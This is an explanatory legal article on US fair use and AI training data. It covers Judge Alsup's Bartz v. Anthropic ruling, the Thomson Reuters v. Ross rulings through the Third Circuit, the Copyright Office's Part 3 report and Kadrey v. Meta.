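# Judge Alsup's Anthropic ruling and US copyright law on AI training data

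## Fair use and what Judge Alsup decided

*Bartz v. Anthropic* is a US copyright lawsuit over the books that Anthropic, which makes the AI service Claude, copied while building its language models. The novelist Andrea Bartz and the non-fiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued in August 2024, for themselves and a proposed class of other copyright owners. They alleged that Anthropic had taken their books from pirate sites and copied them again to train its models. Anthropic argued that all of this was fair use, the rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent.

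On 23 June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that copying books to train a model was fair use, as was scanning books that Anthropic had bought (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Fair Use*, 2025). He did not extend the same protection to the millions of pirated books in Anthropic's permanent collection. Other developers also had a stake in the result. *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) notes that OpenAI and Meta have also argued that training on unlicensed works is lawful.

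### The law he applied

Copyright gives an author the exclusive right to reproduce a work, and fair use is a defence that the copier has to prove. Section 107 of the Copyright Act, printed in the United States Code's *Limitations on exclusive rights*, lists four factors for a court to consider:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the work copied;
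3. the amount copied, in relation to the whole work;
4. the effect of the use on the market for the work or on its value.

The statute gives no formula for combining the factors. The House committee that worked on the text in 1976 thought a general definition of fair use was impossible and expected courts to decide each case on its own facts.

Much of the argument in AI cases concerns the first factor, especially whether a use is "transformative". That term took hold with the US Supreme Court's *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music, Inc.* (1994), a dispute over a rap parody of Roy Orbison's song "Oh, Pretty Woman". The justices asked whether a new work merely takes the place of the original or adds something new, "with a further purpose or different character". They held that the more transformative a use is, the less it matters that the copier makes money from it. They also told courts to weigh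 all four factors together.

The US Supreme Court narrowed the idea in *Andy Warhol Foundation for the Visual Arts, Inc. v. Goldsmith* (2023). Andy Warhol had made silkscreen portraits of the musician Prince from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. In 2016 his foundation licensed one of them to a magazine publisher for $10,000, and Goldsmith received nothing. Although Warhol had added new expression, the silkscreen and the photograph served the same purpose, illustrating a magazine story about Prince, so the first factor favoured Goldsmith. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote for the majority that a difference in purpose is a matter of degree, and that a court must weigh it against the commercial nature of the use. If any new meaning were enough, copyright owners would lose their right to control adaptations, such as the film of a book.

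*Warhol* also contains two instructions that Alsup relied on heavily. A court must look at each specific use, because the same copying may be fair for one purpose and unfair for another. It must also look at what the copier did with the work, regardless of what the copier intended.

Only Anthropic had asked for summary judgment, a ruling without trial that a judge may give when no material fact is in real dispute. Alsup therefore had to resolve every doubtful fact in the authors' favour. This makes his ruling on training stronger, because he found for Anthropic even while assuming that the models had memorised the authors' books almost word for word. His ruling on piracy is more tentative, because it also relied on the authors' version of the facts and only denied Anthropic's bid to avoid a trial.

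The ruling is not binding precedent, because a federal district judge's decision does not bind judges in other districts, judges in the same district, or even the same judge in a later case. The Supreme Court stated this rule in a footnote in *Camreta v. Greene* (2011), which the legal research company Alexi reproduces. Other courts may treat the order as persuasive authority, meaning they can follow it if its reasoning convinces them. A second California judge considered training on books separately, as the law firm White & Case describes in *Two California District Judges Rule*.

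### What Anthropic copied

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in January 2021. That January or February, cofounder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 books that he knew were pirated. In June 2021 he downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis (LibGen), and in July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror. The copies, over seven million in total, included at least two books by each of the three authors. Alsup found that Anthropic could have bought books from the start but preferred to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the "legal/practice/business slog".

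The company later grew uneasy, for legal reasons, about training on pirated books, but it kept them. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, the former head of partnerships at Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world" by other means. Turvey sent an email or two to major publishers about licences and let the conversations lapse. His team then bought print books in bulk from distributors and retailers, many of them second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. According to a Washington Post report excerpted in Price (2026), *Inside an AI Start-Up's Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions*, Anthropic called the effort Project Panama in an internal document and said it did not want people to know about it. Within about a year Anthropic had spent tens of millions of dollars on millions of volumes, according to beSpacific's *Inside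 an AI start-up's plan to scan and dispose of millions*, which covers the same report. The scanned books included every title in the lawsuit.

Anthropic put its pirated and scanned books into one central, general-purpose digital library. It planned to keep every file there "forever", whether or not it ever used the book for training. Training was a separate step, in which engineers browsed the collection and its catalogue data, picked sets of books they thought useful, and combined them with other text into "data mixes". They varied the number and choice of books to see how the models changed. The record showed that they had used portions of all three pirate collections and several subsets of the scanned books.

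Anthropic then copied each selected book in four rounds. Engineers made a working copy from the library file, then a cleaned version without page numbers and running headers. They converted the cleaned version into tokens, the short strings of characters that a model processes as numbers, and training used the tokenised text repeatedly, producing further copies. Finally, the authors said that the finished model held a compressed copy of the book, which Alsup accepted for the purposes of the motion. Anthropic admitted that it could not practically estimate how many copies it had made.

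### One use or several

The case depended on whether Anthropic's copying counted as one use or several. Anthropic argued that it had put the books to a single use, training, and that every earlier step served that use. The authors replied that building a vast library was a separate use. Alsup agreed with the authors, drawing on *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, a 1990s case in which an oil company had paid for the journals in its central library, but its scientists infringed copyright by photocopying articles for their own desk collections. Copies for use at the laboratory bench might have been fair, but the scientists rarely made any. The same company could therefore use the same articles fairly for one purpose and infringe copyright for another.

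Alsup therefore went through the four factors separately for each type of copy.

| Factor | Training copies | Scanned purchases | Pirated library copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose of the use | For fair use | For fair use | Against |
| 2. Nature of the work | Against | Against | Against |
| 3. Amount copied | For fair use | For fair use | Against |
| 4. Effect on the market | For fair use | Neutral | Against |
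| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Summary judgment denied |

The second factor, the nature of the copyrighted work, weighed slightly against Anthropic for every use at issue. Even the non-fiction titles contained protected expression, and Alsup accepted that Anthropic had chosen books like these for the quality of their writing.

### Why training was transformative

Novels are written to be read, but Anthropic used them to map statistical relationships between fragments of text so that a model could produce new text in response to new prompts. Alsup called this use transformative, "spectacularly so".

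The authors first argued that training a model resembles teaching a person to read and write, and that they should be able to forbid it. Alsup replied that people may have to pay to get a book, but not each time they reread it, remember it or draw on it in their own writing. The authors next argued that Anthropic had set out to capture the creative elements of their books. He replied that copyright does not protect methods and principles, and that a person who memorised the modern classics and wrote in a blend of their styles would not infringe copyright. Finally, the authors argued that the law should not let computers do what people do. They cited *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, in which Judge Stephanos Bibas had ruled against an AI developer four months earlier. Alsup found that case different because the tool in it did not generate text.

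The comparison with a human reader is incomplete because a person who reads a book does not make a full digital copy of it, and the statute restricts copying. Alsup addressed the copying itself mainly under the third factor. Anthropic had copied whole books, which normally counts against fair use, but the test is whether the amount was reasonable for the purpose. He gave most weight to how much of the work reached the public in a form that could compete with it, and found that none did on the record before him.

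Alsup thought the authors had a stronger point about necessity. Anthropic could have trained on other books, or on none, if it had paid staff writers for good examples and spent more on computing. But the copying had to be only reasonably necessary, not strictly necessary. A model needs billions of words, which would take millions of books if the training set contained only books, and hundreds of thousands even if it were mixed. Alsup reasoned that once copying on that scale was reasonable, copying any one book was about as reasonable as copying any other. This reasoning favours developers, because the more a company copies, the harder it becomes for any single author to argue that her book was unnecessary. He also found for Anthropic on the fourth factor, rejecting the authors' claims about competing works and lost licence fees.

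### Why scanning was a change of format

Anthropic wanted Alsup to treat the scanning as part of training, and therefore as fair use for the same reason. He instead found it fair on a narrower ground. Anthropic had bought the print copies and was entitled to keep them, and it replaced them with digital files that saved space and made the text searchable. In his view, storage and searchability are not part of a book's creative content, so the change in format took nothing that copyright reserves to the author.

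Alsup was persuaded because the number of copies stayed the same. Each scan replaced a paper book that Anthropic then destroyed, and he saw no evidence that the company had shown, shared or sold the files to anyone outside. He contrasted this with Napster, the music-sharing service, whose defenders had also talked about changing the format of music while users shared millions of extra copies. The authors might have wanted to charge more for digital editions, and Alsup assumed they could have, but he said copyright includes no right to charge different buyers different prices for the same book. Under the third factor, he found that changing the format required copying the whole book.

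Under this order, a company that buys a second-hand paperback, scans it and then shreds it has a strong fair use defense, even though the author earns nothing from the sale. But the holding depends on the company destroying the original and keeping the files internal, so a developer that shared its scans could not rely on it.

### Why later training did not excuse piracy

Alsup found that Anthropic's use of the pirated books was building the library itself. The company had never trained on some of the books, and it kept others after deciding never to train on them again. It had acquired a general stock of texts, without paying, for whatever purposes might come up. He saw nothing transformative in that, since the pirated files replaced copies that Anthropic could have bought and in many cases later did buy.

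Much of the argument came from Anthropic's own lawyer, who conceded at the hearing that you cannot claim a research purpose and then "take any textbook you want", because that would destroy academic publishing.

Anthropic replied that bad faith should not decide a fair use case. Alsup agreed, and said he was judging only what the company had done with the files. Anthropic also argued that a highly transformative end should justify the steps leading to it, relying on *Sega v. Accolade*, a 1992 decision that allowed a software company to copy video games to make its own games compatible with Sega's console. But Accolade had bought the cartridges first and copied them solely for that purpose. Google's book-scanning project, another favourite precedent, started from libraries that already held authorised copies, and the participants guarded the scans closely. Anthropic started without authorised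 copies, and its library lacked internal controls on access.

Anthropic argued last that it could have borrowed the books or bought them used, so the authors might have earned nothing anyway. Alsup replied that it had done neither. On the third factor, he reasoned that almost any copying is too much when a company has no right to hold the book. The fourth factor went against Anthropic too. He wrote that buying a copy later would not cancel liability for the earlier theft, though it might reduce the damages.

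Judge Alsup's ruling that training was fair use covers copies that engineers made from pirated files as well as from scanned ones. A training copy made from a pirated book could therefore be lawful even though the pirated file in Anthropic's library remained open to challenge.

### What the order left undecided

The authors never alleged that any user had received an infringing passage from their books through Claude. Anthropic used software to filter Claude's output before it reached the public, and Alsup wrote that infringing output would have made this "a different case". He also did not rule for Anthropic on library copies that its staff had made for purposes other than training. Hundreds of engineers had access to the library, and the company had not properly accounted for what they did with it.

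The US Copyright Office's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, an official summary of the case, records a holding that the pirated library was not fair use, and much of the order's language supports that reading. But seven weeks after the order, Alsup explained in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Stay* (11 August 2025) that he had only denied summary judgment. Anthropic could still try to prove at trial that it had put the books to only one use and that this use was fair. The jury would find the facts, and he would then decide whether they amounted to fair use.

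Alsup wanted a trial because nobody outside Anthropic knew which pirated books it had trained on. The company had produced a spreadsheet showing the make-up of its data mixes and then taken it back. Alsup wrote in August that, for all the court knew, most of the pirated books had never gone into a model. Authors Alliance, a non-profit that represents writers, pointed out that this creates a problem for the June order, because its distinction between library copies and training copies no longer holds without a record of what went into training. The trial was due to begin on 1 December 2025, but the parties settled in August for around $1.5 billion, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC*.

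Alsup did not need to decide whether a company may download books from a pirate site solely for training, use them at once and delete them, because Anthropic had not used its copies only for training. But he doubted that any defendant could show why it was reasonably necessary to pirate a book that it could have bought or otherwise obtained lawfully. He wrote that such piracy is "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if the copier discards the file immediately after a transformative use. These remarks are dictum, meaning comments on a point that the judge did not have to resolve. Barry Sookman (2025), a copyright lawyer, also concluded that the court had not ruled on the question.

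Alsup's view on pirated books applies only to those the company could have got legally. He distinguished earlier cases in which the copier had no such option, including one about a manual that a secretive group gave only to trainees who had signed confidentiality agreements. His reasoning would not cover a developer that pirated a work nobody would sell or lend.

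## Thomson Reuters v. Ross: why training a rival search tool was not fair use

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross* is a lawsuit over the legal summaries that Ross Intelligence, a start-up that has since closed, used to train a search engine for lawyers. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, one of the largest legal research services. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law, and place them above the judicial opinions on the site. Ross trained its AI on material that a contractor had written from thousands of these headnotes.

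Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled in February 2025 that Ross's training of a rival search tool was not fair use. The US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit affirmed his decision on 29 September 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls this the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

### How Ross used the headnotes

Three computer science students at the University of Toronto founded Ross after entering an IBM competition. They wanted to build a search engine that took legal questions in plain English and returned relevant passages from judicial opinions. Ross had about ten million opinions, all free of copyright, according to the Third Circuit's opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026). But the software needed examples of questions paired with good and bad answers.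 Ross asked to license Westlaw's content, and Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor, as Bibas recounted in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2025).

Ross then bought about 25,000 training memos from a contractor, LegalEase Solutions. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions, which the drafters graded as great, good, topical or irrelevant. LegalEase gave its lawyers a guide to writing the questions from Westlaw headnotes but told them not to paste the headnotes in directly.

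The real headnotes are under seal, so Bibas invented an example from *Feist v. Rural Telephone*, a 1991 Supreme Court decision on what makes a work original. One headnote would pass through the process like this:

1. **Opinion.** The Supreme Court writes that a work is original if its author created it independently, as opposed to copying it from other works, and if it has at least a minimal degree of creativity.
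2. **Headnote.** A Westlaw editor shortens the sentence. Originality now means that "the work was independently created and has some minimal degree of creativity".
3. **Question.** A LegalEase lawyer puts "Does" at the front, changes "means" to "mean" and adds a question mark.
4. **Answers.** The lawyer adds the graded passages. The "great" one would probably be the *Feist* sentence, because drafters most often gave that grade to the passage that Westlaw had linked to the headnote.
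5. **Training.** Ross converts the memo into numerical data, from which the software learns what kind of passage answers what kind of question.
6. **Search.** A lawyer asks Ross what originality means and receives passages from opinions, but no headnote.

Ross therefore gained the editors' wording and often their judgement about which passage supported which point of law. Its search engine had to learn to make the same judgement.

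### Why Bibas changed his mind

Bibas, an appeals judge sitting as a trial judge in Delaware, left fair use to a jury in 2023. Knowing Machines' *thomson reuters v ross intelligence* notes that he declined then to read too much into *Warhol*, and suggested that Ross might win if the facts showed a transformative use. Shortly before the trial, set for August 2024, he studied the material again and decided he had not gone far enough. He postponed the trial, invited new motions and, observing that "a wise man knows when he is wrong", reversed much of his earlier opinion.

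Bibas first had to decide whether Ross had copied anything that copyright protects. Thomson Reuters had accused Ross of infringing 21,787 headnotes, but Bibas ruled on only one batch of 2,830. Ross's own expert had reported that the memo questions for this batch closely resembled the headnotes and differed significantly from the opinions. Bibas compared the questions, headnotes and opinions one by one, and held that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes. The questions followed the wording of those headnotes so closely, and the wording of the opinions so little, that no reasonable jury could disagree. He left the other headnotes for trial, along with the issue of whether some of the copyrights had expired.

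For Judge Bibas, the hardest part of the fair use analysis was the purpose of the copying. Ross's use was commercial, and both companies used the headnotes to help lawyers find cases, which counted against Ross under *Warhol*. But Ross copied the headnotes at an intermediate step, and its customers never saw them. Courts had excused intermediate copying before, as in *Sega v. Accolade*, the video game case that Anthropic later cited in *Bartz*. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court allowed Google to copy code that programmers used to give instructions to software.

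Bibas had relied on the software cases in 2023, but he now gave two reasons not to apply them. First, computer code almost always serves a functional purpose, so rules about copying it do not always suit prose. Second, the companies in those cases had needed to copy code to reach the unprotected ideas in it or to make programs work together. Ross had no such need, because it could have written its own questions from the opinions or paid LegalEase to do so.

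The first reason, the distinction between code and prose, is the weaker one. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, complained that Bibas barely explained how Ross differed from the copiers in *iParadigms*, *HathiTrust* and *Google Books*. Those cases concerned student essays and library books, so the first reason cannot explain them. Necessity is a better way to distinguish them from Ross. A plagiarism checker has to copy the essays it checks, and a book search engine has to copy the books it searches. Ross's engine searched judicial opinions, and nobody objected to its copying those.

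Bibas decided the second and third factors for Ross. The second favored Ross because writing a headnote takes editorial judgement but less creativity than writing a novel. On the third, the amount used, Ross had stressed that it took only a small share of Westlaw's headnotes, which on appeal it put at about 25,000 out of 28 million, according to Law360. Bibas rejected that argument because a small extract can still be the heart of a work, but he found for Ross because Ross made none of the headnotes available to the public.

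Bibas considered the fourth factor the most important and found that it favored Thomson Reuters. Ross had meant to build a substitute for Westlaw, and Bibas also found an effect on a potential market for AI training data. Ross argued that the public benefits from better access to the law. Bibas replied that opinions are already free to read, and that the public has no right to Thomson Reuters's "parsing of the law".

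The table compares his verdicts with Judge Alsup's on the copies that Anthropic made for training.

| Factor | Ross's use of headnotes (Bibas) | Anthropic's training copies (Alsup) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose of the use | Against fair use | For fair use |
| 2. Nature of the work | For fair use | Against fair use |
| 3. Amount copied | For fair use | For fair use |
| 4. Effect on the market | Against fair use | For fair use |
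| Result | Not fair use | Fair use |

The judges agreed only on the third factor, where both gave most weight to how much of the work reached the public. Ross did better than Anthropic on the second factor, but Bibas gave it little weight.

Because AI was changing quickly, he also limited his ruling, noting that "only non-generative AI is before me today". Generative AI produces new text, images or sound, whereas Ross's tool returned text that judges had already written.

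### Whether anyone can own a headnote

Ross argued that a headnote that barely departs from a judicial opinion should not be protected by copyright, because the opinion itself is not. In 2023 Bibas thought that a headnote's originality depended on how much its wording overlapped with the opinion's. In 2025 he compared the editor to a sculptor, who makes a protected work by choosing what to cut from a block of marble. On this reasoning, even a headnote that quotes an opinion word for word is original, because the editor chose which words mattered. Ross replied on appeal that isolating a sentence does not make it copyrightable.

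The Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms (2025), a group supporting Ross, also argued that the merger doctrine rules out copyright in individual headnotes. Under this doctrine, copyright does not protect an expression when there are very few ways to express the idea behind it, because the owner of the words would in effect own the idea. Thomson Reuters (2025) denied that its headnotes had merged with facts or that industry conventions dictated them.

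Westlaw's instructions to editors give the objection some support. Editors must describe the law accurately, generally follow the court's language and, where possible, keep each headnote to 800 characters. That leaves limited room for original wording.

The Third Circuit nevertheless held that the headnotes are original. Copyright requires only a minimal "creative spark", and the judges found it in the editors' choices about which legal issue a headnote covers, which facts and reasoning to include, and how to state the point concisely for someone who has not read the opinion. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes this part of the ruling. Bibas had rejected the merger defence because there are many ways to express a point of law.

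Dave Hansen argued in Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the appeals court got merger wrong and did a disservice to fair use. His objection is strongest against Bibas's comparison with a sculptor, which would protect even exact quotations. It is weaker against the result, because Bibas did not grant summary judgment on any headnote that copied an opinion verbatim, and the 2,243 headnotes all differed noticeably from the opinions they summarised. Each of those points of law therefore had at least two wordings. Two may be too few to defeat a merger defence, but Ross could have used the judge's wording, which was free to use, and its contractor followed the editor's instead.

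### What the Third Circuit decided about fair use

The appeal reached the Third Circuit before any trial because both sides had asked Bibas to send up the questions of originality and fair use. Ross no longer disputed that LegalEase had copied headnotes or that Ross was responsible for LegalEase's actions. At the hearing on 11 June 2026, Ross's lawyer argued that the ruling "brings into question the core technology of the AI revolution", according to the transcript filed with the Third Circuit (2026). Thomson Reuters argued that Ross could have built its product from the court opinions it already had, according to the law firm Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted*.

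Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves, writing for all three judges, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had argued that using headnotes to train software differs from showing them to readers. The judge accepted that the two uses arguably differ slightly, but Ross had trained the software for a platform that answers legal research questions, which is also a core function of Westlaw. The court therefore found the use "minimally transformative at best", and held that it was not fair because Ross had aspired to compete directly with Westlaw and had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose.

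The evidence that Ross competed with Westlaw was unusually clear. Ross compared itself with Westlaw in advertisements and charged similar prices. Its executives hoped customers would treat it as a substitute, and some law firms did switch. However, Ross gave those firms passages from public opinions, not copies of headnotes. A rival that had trained on its own questions might have won the same customers lawfully. The lost business matters to copyright only because the headnotes helped Ross build its product.

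The court noted that Ross's AI created no new expression. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court "went out of its way" to say this was not a generative AI case. Thomson Reuters had asked for a narrow ruling. In a brief quoted in Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*, the company accepted that training on copyrighted work might be fair in other circumstances.

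Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, which campaigns for copyright owners, thinks the decision's reasoning should still worry developers of generative AI (Madigan 2026, *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*). One reason for concern is that the court judged the training by the product it was used to build. A court that took the same approach to a chatbot would ask what people use it for and whether it competes with the works in its training data.

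Ross asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question" (Law360, *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*). The court refused on 2 December 2026, and Ross's lawyers now plan to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, according to *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (Faisal, 2026). Ross had already announced this plan in early October, according to *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review* (PayAuthors, 2026). For now, the decision binds federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands, but not those in California, where Alsup decided *Bartz*.

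### How the facts differ from Bartz

The most important factual difference is that Ross sold lawyers a replacement for Westlaw, the service whose headnotes it had used. Anthropic trained a general-purpose model on novels and non-fiction, and the plaintiffs in *Bartz* did not allege any infringing output. Anthropic's position would have been much closer to Ross's if it had trained a model on Westlaw's headnotes and sold it as a cheaper alternative to Westlaw.

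Another difference is that Ross's engine found existing passages, while Claude writes new text. Alsup relied on this to distinguish *Ross*, and Bibas had not ruled on generative AI. But a tool that writes new text can also replace the work it was trained on. A generative legal assistant might take more customers from Westlaw than a search engine would.

Ross's copying was also less direct. Anthropic copied whole books several times and trained its models on the full text. Ross trained on memos in which a contractor had turned short summaries, called headnotes, into questions and paired them with public court opinions. This difference favours Ross, yet Ross lost and Anthropic won on training, so the amount each company copied cannot explain the opposite results.

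## The Copyright Office's report and the main points of disagreement

The US Copyright Office, the part of the Library of Congress that advises lawmakers on copyright, published its analysis of AI training on 9 May 2025. That was three months after Judge Bibas ruled in *Ross* and six weeks before Judge Alsup ruled in *Bartz*. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) concludes that some training on copyrighted works will be fair use and some will not. The Office had received more than 10,000 public comments, and it took no position on any particular lawsuit.

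### What the Office concluded

The Office says that training a generative AI model on a large and diverse dataset "will often be transformative". People read a detective novel for pleasure, but they might use a language model trained on it to translate emails or correct grammar. But how transformative the training is depends on what the developer builds and how people can use it.

The Office considered the case for fair use strongest for research models and for models confined to a task that cannot replace the originals, such as screening social media posts. It considered the case weakest for an image model that a developer trains further on a popular animated series so that it can generate the characters. A model that learns from sound recordings to produce new music for the same listeners falls in between. The Office called this use "at best, modestly transformative". The case would be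 stronger if the developer used the same model to remove distortion from recordings. Effective filters on what a model can produce also help the developer's case.

Weighing all four factors, the Office thought non-commercial research is likely to be fair use if the output does not reproduce the works. It considered fair use unlikely when a developer copies expressive works from pirate sites to generate unrestricted, competing content, even though the developer could reasonably have bought licences. The Office expected many cases to fall between these two. It also concluded that a developer "goes beyond established fair use boundaries" when it exploits huge collections of copyrighted works for profit and the output competes with those works, especially if it obtained the works illegally.

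For uses that do not qualify as fair use, the Office recommended letting the licensing market develop without government intervention. It opposed a compulsory licence, under which owners could not refuse and the law would fix the price, because such schemes are slow to set up and hard to undo. If the market failed for a particular kind of work, the Office preferred extended collective licensing, in which an authorised body licenses a whole sector but individual owners can still make their own deals.

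### The standing of the report

Courts may find the report persuasive, but it does not bind them. The Office said it was releasing this "pre-publication version" in response to interest from Congress and others, and that it would publish a final version soon, with no substantive changes expected.

Less than 24 hours after the report's release, the Trump administration dismissed Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, who led the Office, according to the law firm Manatt's *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Report on Copyrighted Works in Generative AI Training*. It also dismissed her superior, Carla Hayden, the Librarian of Congress. Perlmutter challenged her dismissal in court, but the dispute does not affect her authority to issue the report because she was in office when it came out. HHR Art Law's *Sneak Peak* (2025) noted that no final version had appeared by July 2025, and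 Cline Williams' *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Part Three in Series on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still described it as forthcoming in late August. Manatt expected the report to carry some weight in AI lawsuits despite its unusual status.

### A second California ruling

Two days after Alsup's order, Judge Vince Chhabria, also of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, ruled on many of the same questions in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelist Junot Díaz, had sued Meta for downloading their books from pirate collections and using them to train its Llama models. Chhabria ruled that the training was fair use on the evidence before him. But he wrote that training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, and he criticised Alsup by name.

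*Training on Trial* (2026), an article in the journal of the Copyright Society, identifies pirated sources and market harm as the two judges' points of disagreement. The table compares their positions with those of Bibas and the Office.

| Question | Alsup (*Bartz*) | Bibas (*Ross*) | Copyright Office | Chhabria (*Kadrey*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does training have a different purpose? | Yes | No, for a rival search tool | Often, depending on the product | Yes |
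| Do lost training licence fees count as harm? | No | Yes | Yes, where licensing is feasible | No, if the use is transformative |
| Does market dilution count as harm? | No | Did not address it | Yes | Yes, if the evidence supports it |
| Does a pirated source matter? | Yes, for library copies | Not at issue | Yes, but it is not decisive | Possibly, but it is not decisive |

### Does the final product decide the purpose?

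Alsup compared Anthropic's models to a reader who hopes to become a writer. He wrote that they trained on books "not to race ahead and replicate or supplant them" but to create something different, as quoted in IPWatchdog's *Judge Calls Anthropic's Training of LLMs on Authors' Works Quintessentially Transformative* (2025).

The Copyright Office had already rejected the comparison between AI training and human learning. It said that a student could not rely on fair use to copy every book in the library in order to learn. It added that people remember books imperfectly, while training uses exact copies and produces a model that can write at superhuman speed. The Office also disagreed that training uses only facts about language and not the author's expression, because models learn how writers choose and arrange words, which is what copyright protects.

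Chhabria agreed that models learn from creative expression and that they do not read as people do. He still found Meta's use highly transformative, because people use Llama to edit emails, translate text and write code, whereas they read novels for entertainment or education. A court can therefore reach Alsup's conclusion about purpose without his comparison to a human reader.

The Office and Bibas both judged training by the product it was used for. Ross lost on that basis, and its lawyer conceded at the appeal hearing that "at some level" its product and Westlaw were the same to a user, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Ross relied on *ASTM v. UpCodes*, an April 2026 decision in which the Third Circuit favoured a website that had republished technical standards word for word. Those standards had become part of building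 codes, and the site's purpose was to tell people what the law is. Ross had a harder case because Westlaw's headnotes already helped lawyers find the law.

Alsup also considered the product when he relied on Claude's ability to generate new text. He and Bibas therefore reached different conclusions about the purpose of the use mainly because the products differed. Courts have not settled how narrowly to describe a product that does many things. A chatbot that corrects grammar can also write a thriller for people who would otherwise buy one. The Office would look at which uses the developer allows. Chhabria thought that training a model specifically to produce competing books could be less transformative than training a general one, though probably still transformative to some degree.

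### Do lost licence fees count as harm?

The authors in *Bartz* argued that unlicensed training deprived them of fees in an emerging market for training licences. Anthropic replied that negotiating with so many owners would cost more than the licences were worth. *What Anthropic's AI Lawsuit Means for the Future of Publishing* includes an extract in which Alsup found support for both accounts and assumed that the authors were right. He still ruled against them because such a market "is not one the Copyright Act entitles Authors to exploit", a passage PYMNTS also quotes.

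Chhabria reached the same conclusion, explaining that counting lost licence fees as harm would be circular. In every fair use case, the owner could have charged for the disputed use, so if the missing fee always counted as harm, the fourth factor would always favour the owner. He relied on *Tresóna v. Burbank High School*, a 2020 case about a school choir. The federal appeals court for California held there that lost fees for a transformative use do not count as harm.

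Bibas took the opposite view of the headnotes. He thought there was an obvious potential market for data to train legal AI, whether or not Thomson Reuters had ever used its own data that way. Ross had the burden of showing that no such market existed or that its copying would not affect that market, and it did neither. His reasoning is compatible with *Tresóna* because he had already found that Ross's use was not transformative.

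The Office's position is harder to reconcile with the California rulings. It accepted that counting every lost licensing fee would be circular, but it would count fees in markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". That test comes from *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, the photocopying case that Alsup used to distinguish Anthropic's library from its training. The Office did not exempt transformative training from the test, so if a developer could have bought a suitable licence, the lost fee would count against the developer.

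The Copyright Office cited press reports showing that some AI licensing was already taking place. The image supplier Shutterstock had reportedly earned $104 million from it in a year, and the academic publisher Wiley expected $44 million from its deals. But the Office doubted that licensing would work for everything, because finding and paying the people behind millions of personal blogs and product reviews could cost more than the material is worth. Where no workable market can develop, it thought the fourth factor might favour fair use.

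Meta's attempt to license books provides evidence for both sides. The company discussed spending up to $100 million, which suggests the books were worth paying for. It then found that authors, not their publishers, generally held the rights it needed, and only one publisher offered a price. Meta gave up on licensing after confirming that a pirate collection contained most of the books on offer from certain publishers.

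The test does not completely remove the circularity. Some companies buy licences because they fear losing a fair use case, so the size of the market partly reflects what they expect courts to decide. The Office acknowledged that legal uncertainty might be distorting the market. But some deals also give developers better-quality copies or material they could not otherwise get, which they would have reason to pay for even if training were clearly fair use.

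### Does a flood of competing works count?

Market dilution is the harm authors may suffer when AI output floods the market with competing works, even if none copies a particular book. Alsup thought the law does not recognise this harm. He wrote that the authors might as well complain that "training schoolchildren to write well would result in an explosion of competing works". In his view, copyright exists to encourage original works and does not protect authors from competition.

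The Office admitted that dilution was "uncharted territory" but noted that the statute refers to any "effect" on the potential market. In the Office's example, if thousands of AI-generated romance novels go on sale, readers are likely to buy fewer of the human-written ones that the AI learned from and will have more trouble finding them. Musicians could also lose income when AI songs take a share of the royalties that streaming services divide among artists. The Office supported this point with the case of a man accused of collecting more than $10 million by fraudulently streaming thousands of AI-generated songs. The case shows how royalties can be diverted, but it is weak evidence about ordinary competition because the alleged scheme did not depend on listeners preferring the songs.

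Chhabria called Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren "inapt" because one person with a language model can produce countless books in a tiny fraction of the time human writers would need. He also reasoned that buying an AI romance novel instead of a human-written one counts as substitution, even if the two books share no protected text. Courts had seldom needed to consider this kind of harm because a single similar book has little effect on the market for another.

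He thought some authors would suffer more than others. AI books would probably do little damage to Agatha Christie's sales, but they might stop the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed. To him, news articles and gardening guides seemed more vulnerable than memoirs, which people often read because of who wrote them.

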